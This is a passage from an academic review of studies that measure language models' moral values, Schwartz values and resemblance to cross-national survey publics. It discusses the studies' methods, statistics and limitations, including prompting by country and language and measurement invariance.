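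These categories make the result hard to interpret. It is doubtful that Russia belongs in the WEIRD group, and the Spanish speakers in the MFQ-2's human data come from Latin America, not Spain. The non-WEIRD group includes populations with very different scores, such as Egypt and Japan, so a model that answered like an Egyptian in Arabic and like a Japanese person in Japanese would get a middling average that describes neither population.

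The significance tests are also weaker evidence than they look. Aksoy treats 100 repetitions as 100 observations, but they come from one model. With enough repetitions, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant. For example, the difference between GPT-4o mini's loyalty scores in the two language groups, 3.67 and 3.60, was significant.

To compare the models with people, Aksoy drew 100 human responses in each of six languages, leaving out Chinese and Farsi for lack of data. GPT-4o mini's overall averages for loyalty and authority did not differ significantly from the human averages. GPT-3.5 matched people on loyalty and proportionality, and Llama matched them on care. But an overall average can match because scores that are too high in one language offset scores that are too low in another. The results by language show large deviations in Arabic and Japanese, and the closest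 and most stable match in English.

In both language groups, all four models scored lowest on equality, below even authority and purity, which complicates the idea that newer models are simply liberal. Several of the MFQ-2's equality items are about whether everyone should have roughly the same income, and agreeing with that is a more demanding position than opposing cheating, as in the vignettes. Low equality scores are not unique to models. Equality is also the lowest-scoring foundation in Egypt and Japan.

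### Playing people from 19 countries

In *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, Münker (2025) prompted six models to answer the MFQ-2 as people from 19 countries, 50 times per country. The models were large and small versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen, all with downloadable weights. Münker concludes that models understate moral differences between cultures and represent Western countries better than non-Western ones.

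The published results don't fit that summary very well. Averaged over the models, South Africa was the closest match, with a distance of 1.235. Nigeria (1.322) was about as close as Belgium and closer than New Zealand (1.773) or Ireland (1.956). The five African countries averaged 1.42 and the five European ones 1.57. Japan was by far the worst match, at 2.970.

"Flattening" describes some of these models much better than others. Most gave different answers for different countries. Qwen 2.5 7B's answers differed significantly between countries on 34 of the 36 items, and three other models' answers did so on at least 21. Only Mistral 7B clearly failed to distinguish the countries. A significant difference can still be much smaller than the one between people in those countries, and Llama 3.1 8B's answers did vary less between countries than people's do.

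A tendency to give high or low ratings, whatever country a model was asked to represent, could explain much of the pattern. Japanese respondents gave unusually low ratings, and five of the six models were farther from Japan than from any other country. Mistral 7B was closest to Japan and farthest from Egypt, where ratings are high. These results would be expected if Mistral 7B tended to give low ratings and the other five models high ones. Centring the scores would test this explanation.

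Larger models were not reliably closer to people than smaller ones. The large Mistral model was much closer than the small one, but the small Qwen model was closer than the large one. The distances also contain an error or reflect an unexplained calculation. The paper describes them as mean absolute differences on a scale from 1 to 5, which cannot exceed 4, yet seven of the 114 values do. Until someone explains those values, even the rankings of countries should be read with caution.

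Both Aksoy and Münker rely on the MFQ-2's human data, which is biased toward people with more schooling. PsyPost (2024) quotes the MFQ-2's researchers as saying that participants were "educated enough to complete the surveys online". A model that disagrees with the Nigerian sample may therefore be closer to, or further from, the views of Nigerians with less schooling.

### Estimates of other people's values

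The largest cross-cultural study, *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2026), measured models' knowledge of people's values, not the models' own values. Aliah Zewail, Alexandra Figueroa, Jesse Graham and Mohammad Atari asked models to estimate how the average person in each of 48 countries would answer a six-foundation questionnaire, then compared the estimates with answers from 90,802 people.

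According to *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026), the team weighted the human data to match each country's age and sex mix. They put every question to several versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o ten times, which produced 103,680 answers, and ran similar tests on models from Meta and Google. They then calculated the Euclidean distance between the estimated and actual scores on the six foundations.

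The GPT models tended to overestimate moral concern in Western countries such as the United States, Canada and Australia, and to underestimate it in countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. They overestimated care and authority in Western countries and underestimated equality and purity in most countries. The largest errors were for the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa.

To check whether English caused the errors, the researchers surveyed another 4,666 people in nine countries where English is not the main language and questioned the models in the local languages. The models still underestimated non-Western populations. A similar pattern appeared with a different theory, which treats moral rules as ways of cooperating, and with data from 63 countries. So the errors don't seem to depend on the language of the question or on moral foundations theory alone.

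*Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?* (Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues, 2026) describes the errors as stereotyping. A less loaded explanation is that the models guess too close to the middle. Compared with the data of Atari and colleagues, a model that estimated a care score of 3.7 for every country would underestimate Egypt by 0.68 and overestimate Japan by 0.67, even if it had no notion that Egyptians are less moral than Westerners. If a stereotype caused the low estimates for non-Western countries, Japan's should also be too low, whereas guessing near the middle should make it too high.

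The findings on Africa also conflict with Münker's, where the models matched African countries slightly better than European ones. The studies used different models and different tasks, since answering as a Nigerian differs from estimating what Nigerians say. Both studies found that models misrepresent moral differences between countries, but they differ on which countries the models get most wrong.

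## What the Schwartz values questionnaires have found

Researchers have used Schwartz's questionnaires to study which values a model ranks highest and whether its answers have the circular structure found in people, where neighbouring values rise and fall together and opposing values trade off. A model can match people on one and not the other, because the ranking is calculated from average scores and the structure from correlations.

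Suppose three people rate power 2, 3 and 4, and achievement 3, 4 and 5, respectively. Three others give the same ratings for power but rate achievement 5, 4 and 3. Both groups average 3 for power and 4 for achievement, so they rank the two values identically. But Schwartz's theory predicts that people who care most about power also care most about achievement, because the two are neighbouring values, and this is true only of the first group.

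Language models often rank Schwartz's values in roughly the same order as people do, though many rank universalism higher. A human-like pattern of relationships among the values has mostly appeared when researchers told models what to value.

### GPT-3's two rankings

Miotto, Rossberg and Kleinberg (2022), in *Who is GPT-3?*, gave GPT-3 the 21-item version from the European Social Survey. They first put each item to the model separately, usually 100 times at each temperature setting. Then they repeated the test with the earlier items and GPT-3's own answers included in the prompt, since a person filling in a form remembers what they have already written. These are the average scores, where 6 is the highest possible:

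| Value | Items asked separately | Earlier answers included |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 5.84 | 5.42 |
| Universalism | 5.92 | 5.39 |
| Benevolence | 5.95 | 5.30 |
| Stimulation | 5.14 | 5.25 |
| Hedonism | 5.17 | 4.01 |
| Achievement | 5.62 | 3.85 |
| Power | 5.34 | 2.92 |
| Tradition | 5.12 | 2.74 |
| Security | 5.87 | 2.69 |
| Conformity | 4.51 | 2.17 |

In the first test, GPT-3 seemed to value nearly everything, but a model that tended to answer 1 would look the same, because low numbers mean strong agreement on this version of the questionnaire. A clear ranking appeared only in the second test, where security fell from third place to ninth.

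Miotto and colleagues thought that the second set of answers agreed with human results, but their human averages look wrong. Security is last at 3.54, below power at 4.03, whereas in a later sample of 49 cultural groups power came last and security was above average. The figures for five values are probably shifted by one column. Moving them back gives 4.63 for security and 3.54 for power, so GPT-3's security score would be almost two points below the human average.

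### Four chatbots and an inference about therapy

In *Assessing the Alignment of Large Language Models With Human Values*, Hadar-Shoval, Asraf and colleagues (2024) gave Google's Bard, Anthropic's Claude 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the 57-item PVQ-RR ten times each. Their human data came from 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups of 129 to 6,867 people each. They centred the scores and compared each model with the median group.

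All four models scored higher than the median group on universalism and lower on achievement, power and face. All except GPT-3.5 also scored higher on self-direction. The models differed on benevolence and conformity.

The researchers were interested in mental health care, where a therapist's values can affect the advice a patient gets. They worried that a model favouring universalism over power might accept whatever a patient wants instead of setting goals for treatment. A model favouring self-direction over tradition might encourage independence and overlook the patient's family and community, which could distress someone from a conservative culture.

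To test whether the profiles predicted the models' advice, the team wrote two mental health dilemmas, one setting universalism against power and the other self-direction against tradition. Each model answered each dilemma ten times. All 80 answers favoured universalism in the first dilemma or self-direction in the second.

The worry about conservative patients is reasonable, but these two dilemmas are little evidence for it. Every model made the same choices, so the test can't show that differences between profiles predict differences in advice. GPT-3.5 chose self-direction all ten times even though it was the only model that did not score above people on it. The team also had no human answers to the dilemmas, and most therapists might have chosen the same options.

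Another problem is that the prompt described each model as designed by its creators to have a certain personality, and had it judge how well each portrait matched what those creators wanted. A model could answer accurately by describing its maker's stated aims, so these are not quite default profiles.

### Rankings in later models

In *Cultural Value Alignment in Large Language Models*, Segerer (2025) gave the 40-item PVQ to Gemini 2.0, ChatGPT 4o and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. All three rated universalism and benevolence items highest. For Gemini and ChatGPT, the odds of a higher rating were about 3.5 times as high for these items as for items about openness to change.

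Segerer expected DeepSeek to show a collectivist pattern, with more concern for others and less for personal success. Only the prediction about personal success held. DeepSeek gave especially low ratings to power and achievement, though the size of the effect is very uncertain. The 95 per cent interval for the reduction in the odds of a higher rating runs from 9 per cent to more than 99 per cent.

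DeepSeek's explanations suggest a reason that has little to do with Chinese culture. It rejected a portrait of someone who wants to impress others, explaining that, as an AI, it had no personal goals or ambitions. Gemini also denied having a personal desire to impress, but chose "a little like me", explaining that its developers and users judge its performance. The two models interpreted "like me" differently, and a comparison of one Chinese model with two American ones can't separate the effect of culture from that of a company's decisions about how its chatbot should describe itself.

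Other studies found similar priorities. Loewen-Colón, Heblich and Birkenbach (2025), in *Research*, report that popular models generally emphasise universalism and concern for others but differ on benevolence, self-direction and obedience to rules. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compared ten leading models with 55 Americans on the 40-item PVQ and reports strong agreement among the models' priorities. Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026), in *STONIC*, gave the same questionnaire to 14 model configurations and found that self-direction, universalism and benevolence ranked highest and power lowest. The much larger comparison by Zhang and colleagues doesn't bear directly on these results, because it inferred Schwartz's values from World Values Survey questions.

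### The prompt that produces a circle

Early studies gave only weak evidence that models' values are structured like those of humans. When GPT-3 could see its earlier answers, its scores for universalism and stimulation had a correlation of −0.94, compared with 0.28 in Miotto and colleagues' human data. Hadar-Shoval and colleagues found some of the expected relationships, such as a correlation of 0.62 between conformity and tradition, but they also found a correlation of −0.47 between self-direction and stimulation, which are neighbours on the circle. Their 40 sets of answers came from only four models, so these correlations largely reflect how those models happened to differ.

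Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024) ran the first thorough test in *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?* They gave the PVQ-RR to GPT-4, Gemini Pro, two Llama models and two Gemma models, presenting all 57 items at once. They used five kinds of prompt, with 300 runs for each prompt at each of two temperatures.

For each set of runs, the researchers calculated the correlations between the 19 values. They used multidimensional scaling, a technique that places strongly correlated values close together on a flat map, and rotated and shifted the map to fit the human one as well as possible. The remaining squared distances between matching points add up to a measure of misfit, where 0 is a perfect match:

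| Information added to the questionnaire | Misfit across models and temperatures |
|---|---|
| None | 0.42–0.92 |
| A title and surname | 0.12–0.71 |
| An age, gender, occupation and hobby | 0.15–0.75 |
| A short character description written by the model | 0.22–0.58 |
| One value to emphasise | 0.10–0.23 |

Rozen and colleagues call the last prompt a value anchor. In it, they told the model to answer as a person who is, for example, "obeying all rules and laws". With this prompt, every model's answers produced a structure close to the circle of values found in people. With the ordinary prompt, the models' answers either hardly varied between runs or were inconsistent across items about the same value. The researchers concluded that a model cannot be treated as an individual with coherent priorities.

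That conclusion goes too far for the models whose answers hardly varied. The human circle describes differences between people. If one person with perfectly stable values filled in the form 300 times, they would give the same answers each time, and there would be no correlations to calculate. A model can therefore fit the circle poorly under the ordinary prompt and still have very stable values. Inconsistent answers about the same value are better evidence against a coherent profile.

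The rankings depended less on the prompt. Many combinations of model and prompt produced rankings that correlated above 0.8 with the human ranking, although GPT-4's ranking under the ordinary prompt matched it very poorly.

### Values held or values known

Rozen and colleagues also examined why anchoring works. A model told to emphasise one value scored that value highest, its neighbours fairly high and values on the far side of the circle lowest. For all the models except the smaller Gemma, the scores followed a smooth wave around the circle.

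A simple calculation shows why this pattern is enough to produce the human structure. Place ten values evenly around a circle, 36 degrees apart. Suppose that a model anchored on the value at angle φ scores the value at angle a as cos(a − φ). The anchor then scores 1, its neighbours 0.81 and the opposite value −1. If the researcher uses every value as the anchor equally often, the correlation across runs between the values at angles a and b is

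r = Σ cos(a − φ) cos(b − φ) / √[Σ cos²(a − φ) · Σ cos²(b − φ)] = cos(a − b)

where each sum covers all ten anchors. Neighbouring values therefore have a correlation of 0.81 and opposite values a correlation of −1. The researcher supplies the differences between respondents by changing the anchor, and the model supplies knowledge of which values go together. It needs no priorities of its own.

This is still an achievement, because the prompt mentions only one value and the model has to infer what someone with that value would think about the other 18. But, like answering accurately as an Egyptian, it demonstrates the model's knowledge. Miotto and colleagues had already warned that GPT-3's training data might have included the questionnaire and the research on it, in which case some of that knowledge could come from Schwartz's theory itself.

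Evidence from inside a model fits this reading. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) compares the internal directions linked to values a model expresses spontaneously with those linked to values it expresses when instructed. The part the two sets of directions share is arranged roughly in a circle, but the differences between them are not. The circle therefore seems to reflect what the values mean, which a model uses whether or not it is playing a role. Finding the circle can't show which values the model favours by default.

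### Links to questionnaires about behaviour

People's values also correlate with particular kinds of behaviour. Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026), in *Teaching Values to Machines*, tested whether the same is true of prompted values in seven models with downloadable weights. In a typical prompt, they asked the model to imagine being a person who greatly values power, including social status and control over people and resources. The model then answered the 40-item PVQ and, separately, five questionnaires about personality, everyday actions, helping others, choosing charities and sharing money in a game.

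The researchers simulated populations by mixing answers from the ten value prompts. In the most successful version, answers from a model with no value prompt represented the 53 per cent of people who have no dominant value. The match to the human value structure averaged 0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.79 when all ten prompts had equal weight.

They then calculated how strongly each value correlated with each behaviour in the simulated population and compared the whole pattern with published human correlations. Averaged over the seven models, agreement was 0.78 for the money game and 0.73 for everyday actions, but only 0.45 for choosing charities and 0.39 for helping. Llama 3 8B showed no meaningful agreement on helping (−0.04).

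A harder version of the test replaced the description of the value with a PVQ that a value-prompted model had filled in. The tested model had to infer the respondent's character from those answers alone. Average agreement fell from 0.59 to 0.42. Some models evidently needed the description, since Qwen3-235B fell from 0.56 to 0.17, but GPT-OSS-120B did slightly better without it.

These results go further than Rozen and colleagues' because a model had to extend a value to new topics. But the "behaviour" consists of answers to more questionnaires, which also followed the value prompt. A model that has learned that power-seeking people give less to others can reproduce the correlation even if it has no tendency to be selfish when it isn't assigned a character. Yehudai and colleagues present the method as a way to simulate people and make no claim about the models' internal psychology.

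### What high universalism and benevolence could mean

The default rankings are harder to interpret because universalism and benevolence are popular with people too. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), which used the 21-item PVQ, 107 of 121 participants put these values above power and achievement. A model that does the same is giving the usual human answer, but many models favor these values more strongly than people do, and that difference needs explaining.

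The models may really have these priorities, meaning that they would favour equality or other people's welfare when it conflicted with something else they usually promote. Or post-training may have taught them a polite manner that happens to match the items. The version of the PVQ in *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) has portraits of people who listen to those who are different, help the people around them and always tell the truth. A company could train a chatbot to do all this as good customer service, and the chatbot would then rate the portraits as similar to itself. A third possibility is that the models pick answers that most people would approve of, whatever they do elsewhere. Schwartz's scale allows for the portraits' appeal by offering four degrees of similarity and only two of dissimilarity.

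Centring corrects for a habit of rating every portrait highly, but not for a habit of rating only the admirable ones highly. GPT-4 may have shown the second habit when it answered under people's names in Rozen and colleagues' study. At a temperature of 0, six of the 19 values had the same centred average of 0.66: both kinds of benevolence, both kinds of self-direction, and the concern and tolerance kinds of universalism. This would happen if GPT-4 gave the same high rating to nearly all of the 18 items that measure those values. Such answers show which portraits it endorses and which it rejects, but not which of the six values it would put first.

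General niceness also doesn't explain why models exceed people more consistently on universalism than on benevolence. In the same runs, GPT-4 scored 0.58 on concern for nature, against a human average of −0.10, but it scored slightly below people on both kinds of benevolence. The ceiling may be part of the reason. Another part may be that benevolence items concern friends and family, whom a chatbot doesn't have, while anyone can endorse peace or equal treatment.

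Dilemmas could help separate these explanations if both options were equally admirable. All four models tested by Hadar-Shoval and colleagues chose universalism over power, but a sincere egalitarian, a polite assistant and a respondent seeking approval would all do the same. A choice between loyalty to a friend and fairness to a stranger would be more informative, because a respondent seeking only approval would have no reason to prefer either answer.

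## What cross-national surveys have found

The best-known finding about language models' values is that they resemble those of people in Western countries. It comes mainly from five studies that first appeared in 2022 and 2023 and used questions from the World Values Survey, Pew or Hofstede. Newer models show much the same tendency in their default answers. But how well "Western" describes a model depends on the topic, the model, and which people within a country researchers compare it with.

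### The early evidence

In the earliest study, *Probing Pre-Trained Language Models for Cross-Cultural Differences in Values*, Arora, Kaffee and Augenstein (2022) tested whether a model's answers change with language as people's answers change with country. They used three multilingual models that predict missing words, including one from the BERT family. They turned 24 questions from Hofstede's survey and 238 from the World Values Survey into sentences with a word left out. For a sentence about having enough time for personal or home life, the score was the difference between the log probabilities of "important" and "unimportant" as the missing word.

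The study tested models in 13 languages, matched each language with one country, such as Romanian with Romania, and used rank correlations to compare the models' scores with the survey results. The models' answers differed between languages but correlated only weakly with the surveys. The study left out English, so it couldn't show whether the models leaned towards English-speaking countries.

The next study looked inside one Western country. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, compared nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, with 60 groups of Americans on 1,498 Pew questions. For each question they divided the Wasserstein distance between the model's answer probabilities and the group's answers by the largest distance possible, then subtracted the result from 1. Identical distributions therefore score 1. These are the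 average scores for an OpenAI base model and a later OpenAI model trained with human feedback:

| Political group | Base model (davinci) | Later model (text-davinci-003) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | −0.111 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 | −0.090 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | −0.087 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | −0.053 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 | −0.057 |

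The base model was most similar to moderates, and the later model to liberals. The later model was less similar to liberals than the base model had been, but its similarity to the other groups had fallen even more. The nearest income group also changed, from Americans earning less than $30,000 to those earning $100,000 or more.

The later model probably scored lower partly because its answers were so certain. It usually gave one option a probability above 0.99, and its approval of Joe Biden was above 99 per cent, while real Democrats disagree with each other. The base model's higher scores do not show that its opinions were more humanlike, since Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that base models' answers were split almost evenly among the options.

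The groups whose answers were closest to those of OpenAI's feedback-trained models were liberal, well educated and well paid, much like the workers who had supplied feedback for a related OpenAI model. Santurkar and colleagues warn that this similarity doesn't prove the workers caused the models to answer this way, because OpenAI hasn't disclosed who supplied the feedback for its commercial models.

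In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) extended the comparison to other countries. They asked one Anthropic model 2,203 Pew questions and 353 World Values Survey questions. They scored similarity as 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon distance (the square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence). The model's default answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries.

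Anthropic had trained this model partly on a written list of principles, some of which encouraged it to consider perspectives from outside the United States, but the model still leaned towards certain countries. The amount of human feedback training also had no strong effect on which countries the model resembled, whereas Santurkar and colleagues found a large change in which American groups models resembled. One possible explanation is that the lean comes mostly from pre-training, which used mainly English text, while feedback affects which people within a country a model resembles.

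Some of the model's answers did not resemble those of any country. When asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, it gave the economy a probability of 1.35 per cent. In the surveys, 41 per cent of Americans, 49 per cent of Turks and 83 per cent of Russians chose the economy.

In an updated version of *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023), Tao and colleagues placed five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, on the Inglehart-Welzel map. By Euclidean distance, all five were closest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries and furthest from African-Islamic ones. They leaned very consistently towards self-expression values, which is good evidence about OpenAI's models but little evidence about other companies'. Nguyen and Ahmad later found the same lean in models from several developers.

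### What a correlation of −0.70 means

In *Which Humans?*, Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023) compared survey answers from 94,278 people in 65 nations with those of a model they name only as GPT. They collected 1,000 answers from GPT to each question and kept 262 variables. GPT's answers were closest to those from the United States and Uruguay, and furthest from those from countries such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan.

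For each nation, they then correlated GPT's average answers with the nation's average answers across all the variables. A nation got a high score if its people and GPT tended to give high answers to the same questions and low answers to the same questions. They correlated these scores with each nation's cultural distance from the United States, which was available for 49 of the 65 nations. The correlation was −0.70, meaning that GPT's answers tended to resemble a nation's answers less the more culturally distant that nation was from the United States.

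The minus sign means that GPT tended to resemble a nation less the further that nation was from the United States. Squaring the correlation gives 0.49, so a linear relationship with distance accounts for about half of the variation in how closely GPT resembled different nations. The correlation doesn't show that GPT closely resembles Americans. In the same data, GPT was an outlier from every nation on two of the main dimensions of difference, which fits the evidence that models often fall outside the human range.

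The figure comes from the survey answers, although the paper's abstract seems to link it to cognitive tasks. In a separate cognitive test, GPT had to choose which two of three things, such as shampoo, hair and beard, belong together. Its choices were closest to those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland.

The −0.70 correlation is partly circular, because the creators of the cultural distance measure calculated it from earlier waves of the World Values Survey. If GPT answers that survey somewhat like Americans, its resemblance to other nations will fall as their answers become less American. Atari and colleagues also checked measures from outside the survey. GPT's resemblance to a nation had a correlation of 0.85 with the United Nations' Human Development Index, 0.85 with the logarithm of income per person and 0.69 with the share of people who use the internet. These results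 make the pattern more convincing, but they also suggest that "rich and developed" might describe it as well as "Western" does. Rich countries and Western countries overlap too much for these correlations to separate the two.

### Differences within Europe

A national average also hides differences among a country's people. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) compared the European Social Survey answers of 50,116 people living in 29 European countries and Israel with those of ten model configurations, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4. The researchers asked each model 47 questions in English, 20 times each, and took its most common answer to each question. They then left out eight questions, many of them controversial, that at least one model never answered.

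For each person and question, the agreement score is

1 − |person's answer − model's answer| / number of options

If a person answers 4 and a model answers 6 on a question with 11 options, the score is 1 − 2/11, or 0.82. A person's overall score is the average across the questions.

Models agreed most with people in Scandinavia and central Europe, and least with people in some Balkan and Baltic countries. Sweden's average agreement was 0.090 higher than Bulgaria's, which is about one step on an 11-option question. Differences between social groups across the whole sample were smaller, with higher agreement among people with more education, higher incomes and white-collar jobs. Protestants scored 0.051 higher than Muslims and Eastern Orthodox Christians, and people who felt most comfortable with their household income scored 0.039 higher than those who found it hardest to manage on theirs.

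Wightman and colleagues tested whether Sweden, for example, scores higher than Bulgaria only because more Swedes belong to the groups that models agree with. They reweighted each country's respondents so that every country had roughly the same mix of ages, incomes, religions and other characteristics. This hardly changed the differences between countries. For GPT-5.5, the standard deviation of the country averages fell from 0.0249 to 0.0241.

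They also tried to predict each person's agreement score. For most models, country alone explained between 15 and 22 per cent of the variation between people, at least about as much as all 15 social characteristics combined. Country and social characteristics together explained 28 to 43 per cent, depending on the model. So a secular, well-paid Bulgarian and a religious, low-paid Swede may both have agreement scores far from their country's average.

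Some results do not fit the idea that the model resembles a rich urban elite. People living on farms or in the countryside had the highest scores of any residential group. The people who spent the least time online and those who spent the most both scored above average.

High agreement scores may reflect caution rather than shared values. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest overall agreement, at 0.745, and Mistral Large had one of the highest, at 0.708, but both often chose the middle of the scale, which is never very far from anyone's answer. On an 11-option question, the middle answer scores at least 0.55 with every person. Wightman and colleagues found that the use of extreme answers didn't explain their main results but might have affected the patterns for these two models.

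### Asking in the local language

Durmus and colleagues translated the questions into Russian, Chinese and Turkish to test whether this would remove the Western lean, which English text might cause. The translations did not make the model's answers most similar to those of people in Russia, China or Turkey. Even in Russian, its answers remained closer to those of people in the United States, Canada and some European countries than to those of people in Russia.

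One question was whether people should be able to call publicly for violent protests. When asked in Turkish, the model answered that they should, although 57 per cent of Turks said that the government should be able to prevent such calls. When the researchers asked in English how someone from Turkey would answer, the model gave the majority's view. It had the relevant information about Turkey, but asking in Turkish wasn't enough to make it use it.

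A much broader test gave a similar result. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, asked GPT-4o mini how justifiable 13 acts are, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). They used the World Values Survey and European Values Study questionnaires in each country's survey languages. They asked every question ten times and weighted the languages by their share of the human interviews. The model's answers varied between languages, but they matched people's answers best in English-speaking and Western European countries.

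Language is also a poor substitute for country. Interviewers use Spanish in Argentina, Mexico and Peru, and English for more than half of their interviews in Nigeria. The language alone doesn't give a model enough information to identify the country the researcher has in mind.

Some models' answers hardly change with language. In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) wrote 224 scenarios, each with two reasonable courses of action, one of them more secular or more favourable to personal freedom. They gave the scenarios to 20 models and repeated the test in Russian with 11 of them. Switching language changed a model's share of secular choices by an average of 3.6 percentage points and its share of choices for personal freedom by 2.9. Ten of the 11 models moved slightly towards personal freedom in Russian, although Russia scores low on the related self-expression axis of the cultural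 map. None of the individual changes was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

The model's role in the scenario seemed to matter much more than the language. Models made the secular or freer choice 80 per cent of the time when judging someone else's behaviour, but 57 per cent when acting as a person's agent. Some of that gap may come from the scenarios, which differed between roles but were the same in both languages. An earlier study by the same team found large effects of language with shorter questions based on Hofstede's dimensions, so the effect seems to depend on the kind of question. GYROval has no human answers that could show whether a change in a model's answers brings them closer to those of Russians.

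### Naming the country

Wedgwood and colleagues tested both remedies on the same questions. They measured how far each model's answers moved from its default answers in English, and how much the movement reduced the gap between the model and people in the relevant country or language group. The estimation prompts in this table named the country and were also in the local language:

| Model | Movement, local language only | Reduction in gap | Movement, estimation prompt | Reduction in gap |
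|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.137 | −0.005 | 0.261 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.105 | −0.010 | 0.209 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.128 | 0.012 | 0.238 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.128 | −0.034 | 0.255 | 0.034 |

Using the local language alone changed the models' answers but made the match slightly worse for three of the four. Naming the country improved the match for all four, though much of the change in their answers did not contribute to the improvement. The net gain was 28 per cent of the total change for GPT-5.4 and 9 per cent for Claude.

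The researchers compared single answers with whole populations, so a perfect match was impossible. If a country divides evenly between two options, either answer leaves a gap of 0.5. In every prompt, they also told the model to choose the option closest to its own view if it was unsure, even when they asked how someone from Egypt would answer. This wording may have reduced the gains too.

Naming a country helped most where its reputation is a good guide to how its people answer. All four models improved most on religion and science, where GPT-5.4 and Qwen3 each reduced the gap by 0.187. Three models improved most on Jordan. Questions about trust in institutions were much harder. GPT-5.4 greatly overestimated trust in India and missed the high level of trust that Chinese respondents reported. It reduced the gap by only 0.010 for Great Britain and 0.025 for the United States, and naming either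 country made Qwen3's answers worse.

The same reliance on reputation can produce stereotypes. Durmus and colleagues asked their model whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable. By default, the model assigned "morally unacceptable" a probability of 0.8 per cent. When they asked how a Russian would answer, the probability rose to 73.9 per cent. Only about 31 per cent of Russians had chosen that answer, the same share as among Americans. Another 42.1 per cent of Russians had called such sex acceptable, but the model assigned that answer a probability of 0.5 per cent. The model's explanation for its choice cited traditional family values and Orthodox Christianity.

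Here the model predicted the wrong majority view and almost no disagreement. This error differs from the one in the PNAS study of 48 countries, where models tended to underestimate moral concern outside the West. Associating Russia with religious tradition could improve a model's estimate of how many Russians believe in God but badly distort its estimate of their views on sex.

Better prompts only partly solve the problem. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) used software to optimise country prompts for GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights. The model's position on the cultural map moved much closer to many African-Islamic, Asian, Latin American and Orthodox European countries, but it still matched a few countries poorly.

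Santurkar and colleagues found similar limits within the United States. They told models to answer as members of 22 groups, tried three kinds of prompt on 500 divisive questions and kept the best result for each question. Most models' answers moved somewhat closer to those of every group, so the groups a model had matched worst usually remained the worst matched.

Models made for a particular language didn't do better either. Wedgwood and colleagues tested Jais, an Arabic model, on questions about Egypt, Jordan and Morocco. Its estimates were 0.022 further from people's answers than the default answers were, while the four larger models all improved. Jais's small size may be the reason.

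### Topics and models that don't fit

GPT-4o mini's answers resembled those of Western publics on only some of the questions that Vicario and colleagues asked. On homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia and casual sex, its answers in all languages stayed near the Western range. Vicario and colleagues describe these answers as more restrictive than those of people elsewhere, but this contradicts their own finding that Western publics are the most accepting. Answers close to those of Western publics must be more permissive than those of most other publics.

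The model's answers were stricter than those of people almost everywhere about cheating on taxes, taking bribes, dodging fares and claiming benefits dishonestly, so this strictness isn't a Western position. Its answers about political violence, which people in nearly every country reject, were generally more permissive and varied widely between languages. An overall similarity score would combine all these results and might still rank a Western country closest to the model.

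The political group a model most resembles also depends on the topic. The feedback-trained OpenAI models that Santurkar and colleagues described as generally liberal were closest to conservatives on religion. When Wightman and colleagues analyzed European responses to only the 21 portraits based on Schwartz's values, country explained much less of the variation in people's agreement with most models than it did for the full set of questions. The full set also covers gender equality and gay rights, on which European countries differ sharply and most models either support equal rights or refuse to answer. A person can therefore share a model's broad values but disagree with it about policy.

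Models also differ from each other. In *Should LLMs Be WEIRD?*, Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia compared five models' answers to World Values Survey questions with those of people in WEIRD countries. BLOOM and the Chinese model Qwen gave more culturally varied answers than the other three, and their answers were less like those from WEIRD countries.

In the GYROval scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked first or second for both secular choices and personal freedom in every role, while GPT-5 was always in the bottom quarter for personal freedom. This suggests that two American companies' models can have quite different default profiles, but the order of the options may have affected the ranking. Didenko and colleagues kept the order fixed, and the secular or freer option came second in 129 of the 141 scenarios they could classify. A model with a slight preference for second options would therefore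 score higher on both secular choices and personal freedom than it otherwise would.

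## Whether the questions measure the same thing in a model

A researcher who concludes that a model values loyalty less than Egyptians do is assuming that the loyalty questions work the same way in both. This assumption can fail even between two human populations, so psychologists routinely test for measurement invariance, which means that a questionnaire relates to what it is meant to measure in the same way in every group.

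### Three levels of comparability

The tests start from a simple model of an answer:

answer = intercept + loading × construct + noise

The construct is the respondent's real level of loyalty, for example, which nobody can observe directly. The loading is the number of points by which the answer rises for each extra point of loyalty. The intercept sets how high people's answers to that item are in general, apart from their loyalty. Researchers then check three conditions, each stricter than the one before:

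- Same structure (configural invariance). The same items have substantial loadings on the same construct in every group. If this fails, the groups' scores may describe different attributes. If it holds, researchers still can't compare the numbers.
- Same loadings (metric invariance). One extra point of loyalty raises the answers equally in every group. Researchers can then compare relationships, such as whether loyalty rises more steeply with age in Egypt than in Japan.
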